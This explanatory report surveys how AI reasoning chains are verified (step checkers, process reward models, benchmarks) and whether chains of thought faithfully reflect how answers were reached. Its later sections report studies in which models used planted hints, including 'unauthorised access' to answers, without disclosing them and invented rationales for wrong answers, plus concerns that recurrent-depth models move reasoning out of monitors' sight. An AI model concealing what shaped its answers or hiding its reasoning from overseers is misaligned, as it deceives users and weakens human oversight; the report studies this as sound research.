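Although much smaller than most of the others, the trained classifier was the best at checking facts, but it was the worst at checking inferences. Entailment data train a model for tasks like comparing one claim with one paragraph, but not for following an argument through several steps. The classifier also rejected too many inferences, whereas the general-purpose models approved too many.

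In 77% of the answering models' chains, the evidence did not fully support at least one factual step, while only 18.5% of the chains contained a faulty inference. But when Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported steps, they found that 21 were true. In most of these cases, the retrieved paragraphs were irrelevant or supported the claim only when combined with outside knowledge. A verifier that treats every unsupported claim as an error would therefore reject many true ones.

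A user should expect lower scores than those in the table, for two reasons. A verifier has to pick the right check for each step, and the best model scored only 64 at sorting steps into facts and inferences. The benchmark also leaves out the hardest cases. Five annotators labelled each step, and Jacovi and colleagues set aside the 18% of chains in which fewer than three annotators agreed on at least one step.

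### Which earlier statements may a step rely on?

Ling and colleagues suspected that ChatGPT missed errors because most of the text before a step has nothing to do with it. They had the answering model number the facts in the question and cite, for each step, the statements it used. They kept everything in ordinary English rather than translating it into formal logic. In their format, case A would look like this:

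- #1. The train leaves at 9:40.
- #2. The trip takes 85 minutes.
- #3. Does the train arrive before 11:00?
- #4 (by #2). 85 minutes is an hour and 25 minutes.
- #5 (by #1, #4). The train arrives at 11:05.
- #6 (by #3, #5). The answer is no.

To check step #5, the verifier receives only #1, #4 and #5. A chain passes if every step passes. These are ChatGPT's average results on the six sets of problems.

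| Method | Sound chains approved | Faulty chains caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole chain | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| Step by step, with all earlier statements | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| Step by step, with cited statements only | 85% | 54% | 69% |
| The same, without a worked example in the prompt | 75% | 31% | 53% |

Showing the verifier only the cited statements raised its accuracy by 12 points. Removing the worked example of how to check a step from the prompt lowered accuracy by 16 points, so the example matters at least as much. Even the best version missed almost half of the faulty chains. It caught only 6% of the faulty chains in a task where the model joins the last letter of each word in a list, perhaps because each step there depends on all the steps before it.

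The method also creates a new kind of error, because the citations can be wrong. In one problem, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less in April. ChatGPT correctly subtracted 0.35 from 0.81 but cited only the statement about April, so the verifier rejected the step. This is a false alarm if the verifier is only meant to check the arithmetic, but not if the citations count as part of the explanation. When Ling and colleagues used the verdicts to discard chains before a vote, the final answers became slightly less accurate on all six sets, partly because of rejections like this one.

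Checking steps against their premises does not catch a misreading of the question. When asked how many pennies a girl has, ChatGPT converted her ten quarters into 250 pennies and added them to the total. The arithmetic was correct, and the verifier did not flag an error.

It can also be hard to tell where an error began, because a wrong step may look harmless until a later one makes the problem obvious. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) presents a method called PRO, which looks separately for where an error shows and where it started. On faulty solutions to school mathematics problems, PARC, an earlier method that checks each step against its premises, found the first error in 58 to 78% of cases, depending on the checking model. PRO found it in 68 to 81%. PRO was also less likely to flag errors in sound solutions, with 91 to 95% accuracy against 75 to 89% for PARC.

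### Learning from labelled steps

Ling and colleagues used an ordinary chatbot as the judge. A model trained to score steps is called a process reward model, because developers often use its scores as rewards when training an answering model. The best-known training dataset for such models is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected from human labellers. It has about 800,000 labels for steps in 75,000 solutions to maths problems.

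The labellers marked a step as positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They knew the right answer but did not see a reference solution, because seeing one might have biased them toward its method. To qualify, a labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a set of test questions. Most of the solutions they saw had wrong answers but high scores from the current version of the verifier, so their labels were concentrated on errors it missed.

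The process reward model reads a solution and predicts the human label for each step when it reaches the end of that step. Training raises the probability it gives to the correct label, and the model can then score every step in one pass. Lightman and colleagues had their model choose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time. They also tested it on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. Its choices had the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a verifier trained only on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

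These results show that step labels help a verifier choose right answers, but not how often its verdicts on steps are correct. Lightman and colleagues give examples of errors it missed. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag holding one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves one back, and the task is to find the probability that each bag ends up with the colours it started with. The solution counts five ways for this to happen, but there are ten, because after Alice's move Bob has two balls of the same colour and can return either.

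The labellers stopped at the first negative step. According to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), this convention exists because it is unclear what counts as a correct step after an earlier one has gone wrong. In case C, for example, the arrival time of 11:10 follows from the mistaken hour and a half, but it is false. Under Balcan and colleagues' definition, which takes the earlier steps as correct, it would count as correct. Jacovi and colleagues leave the correctness of an inference undefined if it follows a faulty one. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, count every step that derives from a mistake as wrong. A verifier can therefore score differently on two benchmarks just because they label the later steps differently.

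Most process reward models see only the text up to the step they are scoring. This is a problem with newer answering models, which often try an idea, notice that it fails and go back. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier that also sees the later steps and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. In their analysis, the verifier put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and in 15.7% with them. Part of the gain comes from no longer counting a false start as an error if the model later abandons it. That seems sensible for judging whether the explanation supports its answer, but the verifier needs the complete explanation before it can score any step.

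### Writing a critique before the verdict

Both the entailment verifier in the last section and Lightman and colleagues' model produce a score without any reasoning of their own. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained verifiers to write a critique of the solution first. The critique goes through the solution step by step, and then the model says whether the answer is correct. Because the model may write a different critique each time, they sample *K* of them, usually 32, and average the probability of "Yes":

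*s* = (1/*K*) × [*p*(Yes | critique 1) + … + *p*(Yes | critique *K*)]

In one example, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and gets Netflix for $10, plus two other services that cost $10 each, with a 20% discount for taking both. The solution prices the two services at $8 instead of $16 because it counts the $10 only once. A verifier trained as a classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. A critique that recalculated the price exposed the mistake, and the average score over critiques was 0.0015. The method is not always this decisive. For a wrong solution to a harder algebra problem, the classifier's score was 0.827 and the average over critiques was 0.438, just low enough to reject it.

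Another model wrote the critiques used to train the verifier. The researchers gave it a solution with the right answer alongside the one to be judged, and kept only critiques that reached the right verdict. On a set of school mathematics problems, using the verifier to choose among an answering model's solutions raised the answering model's accuracy from 73% to 93.4%. On harder competition problems, which the verifier had not trained on, accuracy rose from 28% to 44.6%.

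A critique is easier for a person to check than a number alone. But a critique is itself an explanation, and the training doesn't guarantee that its reasons are right. The filter checked only the verdict, so a critique that correctly rejected a solution but gave the wrong reasons would have passed.

### Combining the scores

Once each step has a score, a rule has to turn the scores into a verdict on the explanation. Let *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ be the probabilities that the verifier gives to the steps being correct. There are three common rules:

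- Product: *S* = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ
- Minimum: *S* = the lowest of *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ
- First failure: report the first step with a score below 0.5, and approve the explanation if there is none

The rules can disagree sharply, as these invented scores show.

| Step scores | Product | Minimum | First failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteen steps at 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.95 | None |
| 0.99, 0.55, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.55 | None |
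| 0.99, 0.40, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.40 | Step 2 |
| Thirteen steps at 0.55 | 0.0004 | 0.55 | None |

The product of the step scores has the clearest meaning. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole explanation is correct. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) defines the score of a solution this way, as do Lightman and colleagues. But every score below 1 lowers the product, so a long explanation can score worse than a short one even if every step looks good. If the verifier scores each step slightly too low, the product can be far too low.

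The minimum doesn't penalise length, but it depends only on the weakest step, so an explanation with one doubtful step can score the same as one in which every step is doubtful.

First failure is the natural rule for locating an error, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) applies it with the 0.5 cutoff. With that cutoff, the rule approves the same explanations as the minimum score would, and it also identifies the first step that scored too low. However, it would approve the thirteen steps scored at 0.55, even though those scores imply that the steps are almost certainly not all correct.

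There is little evidence that the choice between the product and the minimum of the step scores matters much for picking right answers. Lightman and colleagues' verifier picked a right answer on 78.2% of 500 problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, a difference of three problems. When they counted neutral steps as bad instead of good, the minimum was slightly ahead, at 77.8% against 77.4%.

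### Planting errors in correct reasoning

To measure how often judges are right about steps, Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, introduced controlled flaws into reasoning with no known errors. They took 450 chains (median length 13 steps) from PRM800K in which human labellers had marked every step as positive. In each chain, a language model rewrote one step from the middle so that it still looked plausible but no longer followed. For example, "add 19*x*" might become "subtract 19*x*".

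The three judges tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and DeepSeek-V3.1. All were general-purpose models working from instructions, so the results do not directly show how verifiers trained for the task would perform. The benchmark tests whether steps follow and whether any are missing, which is not what this report means by faithfulness, despite the benchmark's name.

In the first experiment, the judge received one step and everything before it, and had to classify whether the step followed. In the second, it received the whole chain and had to give the number of the faulty step or report that there was none. Mittal and Arike repeated both experiments on the undamaged chains to measure false alarms.

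| Judge | Planted steps caught | Good steps flagged | Planted step located exactly in whole chain | Perfect chains flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most planted bad steps, but it also flagged nearly three in ten good ones. A judge can catch more errors by flagging more steps, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. o4-mini was the best of the three judges on the two measures combined.

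The judges were much better at noticing that a chain contained an error than at locating it. They reported some error in 88 to 94% of the damaged chains, but the best of them named the right step in only 68%. They tended to pick a step that was too early. About four in five of the errors they reported were within two steps of the real one, so their verdicts would still be useful to a person who also checked the nearby steps. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found a similar gap in records of models using software tools. Its strongest judge, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases.

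Planted errors differ somewhat from natural ones. Mittal and Arike left the later steps unchanged, so a judge reading the whole chain could detect the planted error because later steps contradicted it. In ordinary reasoning, the later steps usually build on the mistake. The judges may also have relied on surface cues in the rewritten steps. Some of the "perfect" chains probably contain flaws that the human labellers missed, so not every flag on them was a false alarm. But missed flaws seem unlikely to account for most of the flags, since even the judge that flagged the fewest of these chains flagged 40%.

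The steps in which o4-mini caught the planted error contained more mathematical symbols than the ones it missed. It caught 93 to 95% of the errors made by swapping a number or an operator, but only 81% of those made by rewriting a moderate amount of the sentence. The 81% figure is rough because there were only 37 of these larger rewrites. If it holds up, explanations in law or medicine may be harder to check, because they contain few symbols.

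The third experiment tested whether judges detect missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10 and 70% of the middle steps of each chain and had the judges rate its completeness from 0 to 4. When they deleted 70% (six steps in a 13-step chain), the ratings still averaged 2.95 from GPT-4.1, 3.29 from DeepSeek-V3.1 and 2.91 from o4-mini, compared with an average reference rating of 2.17.

GPT-4.1 supplied these references, this time with access to the original chain and the deleted steps. The experiment therefore compares the judges with another model's assessment, or with GPT-4.1's own when it is the judge. A high rating isn't always a mistake, because the deletions were random and a reader can often fill in a missing line of algebra. It is more worrying that the judges' ratings correlated only weakly with the references across chains. Even with 70% of the middle steps deleted, the best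 correlation was 0.33, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was close to zero when few steps were missing.

### When errors are rare

A judge that catches 92% of bad steps and flags 10.4% of good ones sounds accurate. How far a user can trust its alarms depends on how common bad steps are. Suppose that 5% of steps are bad, and consider 1,000 steps:

- Of the 50 bad steps, the judge flags 0.92 × 50 = 46.
- Of the 950 good steps, it flags 0.104 × 950 ≈ 99.
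- It raises 145 alarms in total, and 46/145, or about 32%, are right.

Two out of three alarms would be false. In Pandit and colleagues' benchmark, however, 780 of the 1,860 steps (42%) are wrong, so 86% of the same judge's alarms would be right, even if the judge's error rates didn't change. As answering models make fewer mistakes, a verifier has to become more accurate to keep the same share of its alarms correct.

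False alarms also accumulate over a long explanation. If the judge made its errors independently, the chance that it would flag at least one step in a perfect 13-step chain would be:

1 − (1 − 0.104)¹³ ≈ 0.76

When o4-mini read whole chains, it flagged 40.4% of the perfect ones, far fewer than 76%. This doesn't prove that its errors on separate steps are related, because reading a chain once is a different task from making 13 separate judgements. Either rate is too high for a rule that rejects an explanation after a single alarm. To flag only 5% of perfect 13-step chains, a judge with independent errors could flag at most about 0.4% of good steps. For solutions with 154 steps, such a judge would flag 79% of the perfect ones even if it flagged only 1% of good steps.

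Wang and colleagues had a panel of four models check the long reasoning in the 1,920 competition solutions for flaws. The panel found a flaw in 372 of the 384 solutions with wrong answers, but also in 505 of the 1,536 with right answers. Some of those 505 must have reached the right answer by bad reasoning, and in others the panel must have raised a false alarm. No one labelled the steps by hand, so the proportions are unknown.

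### How verifiers score on harder tests

The standard benchmarks for step checking are ProcessBench and PRMBench. In ProcessBench, a verifier has to find the first error in a solution to a mathematics problem or report that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of *a*, the accuracy on faulty solutions, and *b*, the accuracy on correct ones, which is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*) (*Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, 2026). A verifier that approves almost everything therefore scores low. For example, one that is right about 98% of the correct solutions but only 10% of the faulty ones scores 18 out of 100. PRMBench tests a verifier's verdicts on steps in solutions where a model has inserted errors, and it uses a different average.

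These scores come from Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, whose paper appeared in November 2026.

| Verifier | Kind | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPRM, 14 billion parameters | Trained | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| GenPRM, 7 billion parameters | Trained | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| Math-Shepherd, 7 billion parameters | Trained | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| o1-mini | Judge | 87.9 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 61.9 | 66.8 |

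Special training lets a fairly small model beat GPT-4o on both benchmarks. But o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, is well ahead of the trained verifiers on ProcessBench without any special training. The judges that Zhang, Jiao and colleagues list for these two benchmarks all date from 2024, so newer ones would probably do better.

High scores on these benchmarks do not carry over to harder material. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions to olympiad problems, many of which require a proof, from three leading models of 2025. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the steps and failed any step that lacked enough justification. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model that scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, scored 37.3 at finding the first error in these solutions. Llama-3.3-70B, an instructed judge, fell from 58.0 to 2.5. Weaker verifiers approved nearly every step. In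 one proof, a model made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and a fairly strong open judge accepted it.

The best judges did much better. GPT-5 scored 85.8 when it had to label every step, but only 69.7 when it had to name the first error. Performance does not seem to have improved much since. Wang and colleagues ran the same test in 2026 with GPT-5.4, which scored 85.3. With their own, more detailed prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 69.5. They did not use ProcessBench, because its solutions are much shorter than the reasoning that current models produce.

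Opus 4.6 was usually right when it flagged a step, but it missed more than a third of the errors. Using several judges can make up for this, because they miss different errors. Wang and colleagues had three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, list the flaws they found and then debate them. The group scored 82.3, 13 points above the best single copy, and cost about a sixth as much as one pass by Opus 4.6. Combining the lists without a debate captured most of the benefit, and did better than a debate in two of the six groups they tested.

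A majority vote did much worse, since judges that detect the same flaw often assign it to different steps. Pandit and colleagues also found that voting barely helped when they ran a smaller judge many times with little reasoning per run. Allowing longer reasoning in a single run raised its score from 60 to 71.

Nearly all of these tests use mathematics, where it is relatively clear what counts as an error. Wang and colleagues also used DeltaBench, a collection of long reasoning that covers code, science and general questions as well as mathematics. The group of three scored 61.5 on DeltaBench, and Opus 4.6 scored 58.4.

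## Does a supporting explanation show how the answer was reached?

When a verifier approves an explanation, it has judged that the answer follows from the stated reasons. It is tempting to conclude that the model reached its answer by way of those reasons. This argument shows why approval cannot establish that:

1. The verifier receives the question, the explanation and the answer, and nothing else.
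2. Two models can write the same explanation and answer after different computations, so that the text truthfully describes one computation but not the other.
3. Given the same text, the verifier is equally likely to approve it in both cases.
4. Approval therefore cannot, by itself, certify that an explanation is faithful.

Different computations can produce identical text. For example, a program could store the text of case A and print it whenever someone asks about the train. The program would do no arithmetic, but no reader could tell its reply from that of a model that did the sum.

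A verifier's approval can still be evidence that an explanation is faithful. Suppose 80% of a model's explanations are faithful, and a verifier approves 90% of the faithful ones and 60% of the others. Of 100 explanations, it approves 72 faithful and 12 unfaithful ones, so an approved explanation has an 86% chance of being faithful, up from 80%. But if the model's unfaithful explanations are as well argued as its faithful ones, the verifier approves 90% of both, and the chance stays at 80%. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how often models write good arguments that had little to do with how they reached their answers.

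A faithful explanation also need not support its answer. A verifier that checks support would therefore fail as a test of faithfulness, because it would accept case D, where the explanation omits the note that the answer came from, and reject case E, where the explanation truthfully cites it.

### Answers taken from a hint

Researchers can create case D on purpose. Anthropic did so in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. The researchers checked that the model had used the hint, then looked for any mention of it in the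 chain of thought.

Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. For the class of hints that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were on average substantially longer than the ones that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting it to be brief.

Some hints pointed to wrong answers, and the models often invented reasons for those answers. In Anthropic's illustration, a medical question about which of four things increases cancer risk comes with a hint pointing to fish. The model argues at length for fish and never mentions the hint. A verifier that checks only support could approve this explanation, while one that also checks facts might catch it. But when the hint is right, the model can give true reasons for a correct answer, so the text contains nothing for either verifier to flag.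 Anthropic did not run verifiers on these explanations, so the share that would have passed is unknown.

The researchers also tested whether ordinary training would fix the problem. They trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems and rewarded it only for right answers. Their theory was that a model that relies more on its written reasoning would also report more of what influenced it. The rate at which Claude mentioned hints first rose by 63% of its starting value on one set of questions and 41% on another, but then levelled off at 28% and 20%, even with much more training.

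In another experiment, models were rewarded for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. They learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

Anthropic acknowledges that these tests were artificial. People rarely slip answers into their questions, and a model could answer the test questions without any written reasoning. The later objections to the study concern its use of questions that don't require written reasoning and its assumption that a faithful explanation must mention the hint.

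### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Even when nobody has planted a hint, a model can write a good argument for an answer it reached in some other way. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", each in a separate conversation. Sometimes a model consistently answered yes to both or no to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. The researchers tentatively suggest that the wording of a question inclines the model toward "yes" or "no", and the model then writes an argument to fit. These are the shares of pairs that showed this pattern.

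| Model | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 0.04% |

A verifier normally receives one question at a time, so it cannot detect that the model has given contradictory answers to two questions. One of those answers must be wrong, and a verifier that checks facts and steps may find the error behind it. But the other answer may be right and have a sound argument, even though the same bias produced it.

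Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the lowest rate in the table, yet it failed to mention the hint in three quarters of Anthropic's cases. These results are compatible because Anthropic counted only replies that a hint had influenced, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs, including the great majority in which no bias was strong enough to produce a contradiction. The low rates therefore show that such a bias seldom determines the answers of better models, but these models may still fail to disclose the bias when it does.

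### Does the answer depend on the text?

Rerunning the answering model can sometimes distinguish case A from case D, which comparing texts cannot do. If the model has already taken its answer from a note, it should give the same answer when its reasoning is cut short. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a measure called causal importance of reasoning (CIR) in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

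Suppose a model writes a chain of thought of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words) and then gives an answer. The researchers cut the chain after the first *k* tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record *p*ₖ, the probability it gives to its original answer. They do this for every *k* and compare each result with *p*ₙ, the probability after the full chain:

CIR = (1/*n*) × [JS(*p*₁, *p*ₙ) + JS(*p*₂, *p*ₙ) + … + JS(*p*ₙ, *p*ₙ)]

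JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

JS(*a*, *b*) = *H*((*a* + *b*)/2) − ½[*H*(*a*) + *H*(*b*)], where *H*(*x*) = −*x* log *x* − (1 − *x*) log(1 − *x*)

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 when the probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question and researchers cut its chain of thought at four evenly spaced points. If the probability of the final answer is 0.5 at the first three points and 1 at the last, the divergences are 0.31, 0.31, 0.31 and 0, and the CIR is 0.23. If the probability is 1 at all four points, the CIR is 0, because the answer was fixed before the model wrote anything.

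The maximum score depends on how many answers a question allows. If a model starts out undecided on a yes-or-no question and never leans toward the answer it ends up rejecting, its score cannot exceed about 0.31, whereas on a question with many possible answers the score can come close to 1. This may be one reason Yu and colleagues preferred questions with many possible answers. Double-checking also lowers the score. A chain that reaches the answer halfway through and then confirms it scores lower than one that reaches it at the end, even if the answer depends on the text just as much.

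The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), is closer to what a verifier does. It asks whether another model can recover the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears word for word in the chain, to prevent leakage. They then have GPT-4o mini predict the answer twice, once from the question and the cleaned chain *t*′, and once from the cleaned chain alone:

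SR = 1 if prediction(question, *t*′) = prediction(*t*′), and 0 otherwise

The score for a task is the average over its questions. Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive, because a chain can score well with steps missing. A chain would also score 1 under the formula if GPT-4o mini made the same wrong prediction both times.

A low score seems to be weaker evidence of vague reasoning than they take it to be, because a good explanation can leave out whatever the reader already knows from the question. The explanation in case A, for example, would probably fail because it never mentions that the question was about 11:00.

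### What rewarding right answers does to the reasoning

Yu and colleagues used the two measures to study reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the standard way to train reasoning models. The model attempts many problems, a program checks each final answer but not the reasoning, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and problems that a program can grade.

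Training improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, so cutting the reasoning short made little difference to the answer. Tasks that started with low scores on both tended to end with low scores. In geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes and line equations and calculated where the lines met. In puzzles that apply a series of operations to a grid of numbers, its accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate grids.

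The researchers suspected that the model did not need written reasoning for many of these tasks, so they trained other copies of it to answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, these copies did about as well as the model that reasoned in writing, and on average were five percentage points more accurate. On tasks where either measure had ended high, the model that reasoned in writing was 18 points more accurate. This is good evidence that CIR and SR track something real, because they predicted where the model would do worse without written reasoning.

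The results are more positive than the paper's title may suggest. CIR did not fall on 21 of the tasks, and both measures reliably rose on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The models were also small (at most 7 billion parameters) and had no earlier training of this kind.

Two methods raised the scores. The first was to show the model good reasoning before reinforcement learning began. The researchers picked eight tasks on which both measures had been close to 0, and had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write out solutions as if teaching a student. They then trained Qwen on the reasoning in these solutions but not on the final answers. These are the approximate scores after the reinforcement learning that followed.

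| Worked examples shown first | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the examples and reached 50 to 63% with the larger sets. So on these tasks, the model seems to have ignored written reasoning at first because it could not yet produce any that helped.

The other way was to add one of the measures to the reward:

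reward = score for the answer + *α* × SR, or reward = score for the answer + *β* × CIR

The best results came with *α* and *β* set to 1. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward. The model could earn the SR bonus by copying the question into its reasoning, since GPT-4o mini would then have the question in both conditions. The researchers therefore also scored the reasoning with any restatement of the question removed, and SR still improved. The bonus did not reliably raise accuracy on tasks where the model started near zero, because it contains no information about how to solve them.

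A high CIR means that the answer depends on the text, which is necessary but not sufficient for a chain of thought to be faithful. The text could influence the answer and still misdescribe how the model reached it. A low CIR is also ambiguous. A current model can probably do the train sum without writing anything, so its CIR would be near 0 in both case A and case D, even if the text in case A accurately describes a sum the model did internally.

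### Is leaving out the hint unfaithful?

Hint tests count an explanation as unfaithful if it omits a hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that such an explanation may only be incomplete. A language model performs many operations in parallel, so a chain of thought, which is a single sequence of words, must leave some of them out. An explanation that omits one influence may still describe others accurately.

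Zaman and Srivastava tested three small open models, two from Meta's Llama family and Google's Gemma 3 4B, with three types of hint: a professor's opinion, a label hidden in the question's formatting, and black squares marking the suggested option. As in earlier studies, the usual test classified at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. They then applied two other tests to these explanations.

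One test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. Under the professor hint, the answer changed for about 20 to 40% of the explanations from Llama 3.2 3B, and mostly for fewer than 20% of those from the other two models. The other test trained the model to forget a single reasoning step and checked whether the answer changed. At least half of the explanations from Llama 3.2 3B contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. This standard is generous, because one such step makes the whole explanation count as faithful.

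They also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances to do so. They sampled 128 replies to each question and kept the *n* replies that switched to the hinted answer. If *c* of these mention the hint, the probability that at least one of *k* randomly chosen replies mentions it is:

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With the professor hint and *k* = 16, this probability came close to 0.9 for Gemma but stayed below 0.5 for the Llama models. With the other two types of hint, extra samples made almost no difference.

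Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign that the explanations are incomplete, and say that the curve would stay flat if they were unfaithful. But the probability rises with *k* whenever each reply has some chance of mentioning the hint. If that chance is 13%, the probability that at least one of 16 replies mentions the hint is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. Someone who read a single reply would still find the hint missing 87% of the time. The flat curves for the other two hints are more informative, and they count against the models.

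Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful depends partly on how faithfulness is defined. Barez and colleagues require an explanation to name everything that causally mattered, which includes a hint that reversed the answer. No explanation can list every influence, but leaving out one that decided the outcome is different from leaving out a detail. A manager who hires a cousin and cites only the cousin's experience gives a misleading explanation, even if the experience also counted.

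Zaman and Srivastava are more persuasive when they argue that an explanation that omits the hint may still have helped produce the answer. They used causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of the hint's effect that passes through the chain of thought from the part that bypasses it. Some of the effect passed through the chain of thought even when the text never mentioned the hint. In such cases, the hint seems to shape the argument, which then helps determine the answer. Anthropic's figures therefore do not mean that three quarters of Claude's chains of thought played no part in its answers. But a verifier that approved one of these arguments still could not identify what had shaped it.

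### When a task is too hard to do without writing

Another reply is that models can rationalise easy answers but cannot do so on hard tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, bases this argument on the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that this depth limits how far a model can think in a single step. To go further, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in, much as a person uses scratch paper.

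If a task is hard enough, a right answer is evidence that the written reasoning helped produce it. Emmons and colleagues make a similar case in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), distinguishing a chain of thought that rationalises an answer from one that computes it. If they are right, the argument from identical text is weaker on hard tasks. Someone could still build a program that prints a stored solution, but a model given a hard problem that is new to it has no such solution to print.

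Yu and colleagues' results fit this reply, since CIR or SR was high on the tasks where training without written reasoning made the model less accurate. Anthropic also accepts that it can't rule the reply out, because its questions were too easy.

The reply applies only to reasoning that comes before the answer, since text that a model writes afterwards cannot have helped produce the answer. But a verifier often receives only an explanation written afterwards. OpenAI, for example, has hidden the raw chain of thought from users since its first reasoning model.

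A task must also be hard given everything in the prompt. Even a difficult question becomes easy if the prompt includes a note with the answer. This may be why Anthropic found that its models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, where a hint saves more work.

Finally, the reply shows that the model relies on some of the text to reach its answer, but not that the text includes everything that influenced the answer. A model could need to write out its algebra to solve a problem and still leave out why it chose one method over another.

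### OpenAI's Astra

The boundary between easy and hard tasks depends on how much a model can do without writing. In a November 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak listed a shift toward reasoning in a model's internal states as one of four developments that could make chains of thought uninformative. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used one such technique, recurrent depth, in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. A model with recurrent depth runs the same layers several times before it produces the next token, so it can do more successive calculations without writing.

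According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, feared that developers would extend the technique until almost all of their models' reasoning was hidden. Several experts told Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it set for other companies.

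OpenAI replied that it had limited its use of the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the computation in its most advanced models, including Astra, was less than twice as deep as in GPT-4, according to a Chinese translation of his post in 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家回应"AI推理不透明"争议* (2026). If so, the report alone does not refute the argument from difficulty. A model with twice the depth can do longer calculations in one step, but it would still have to write out its intermediate work on a problem that takes thousands of successive steps.

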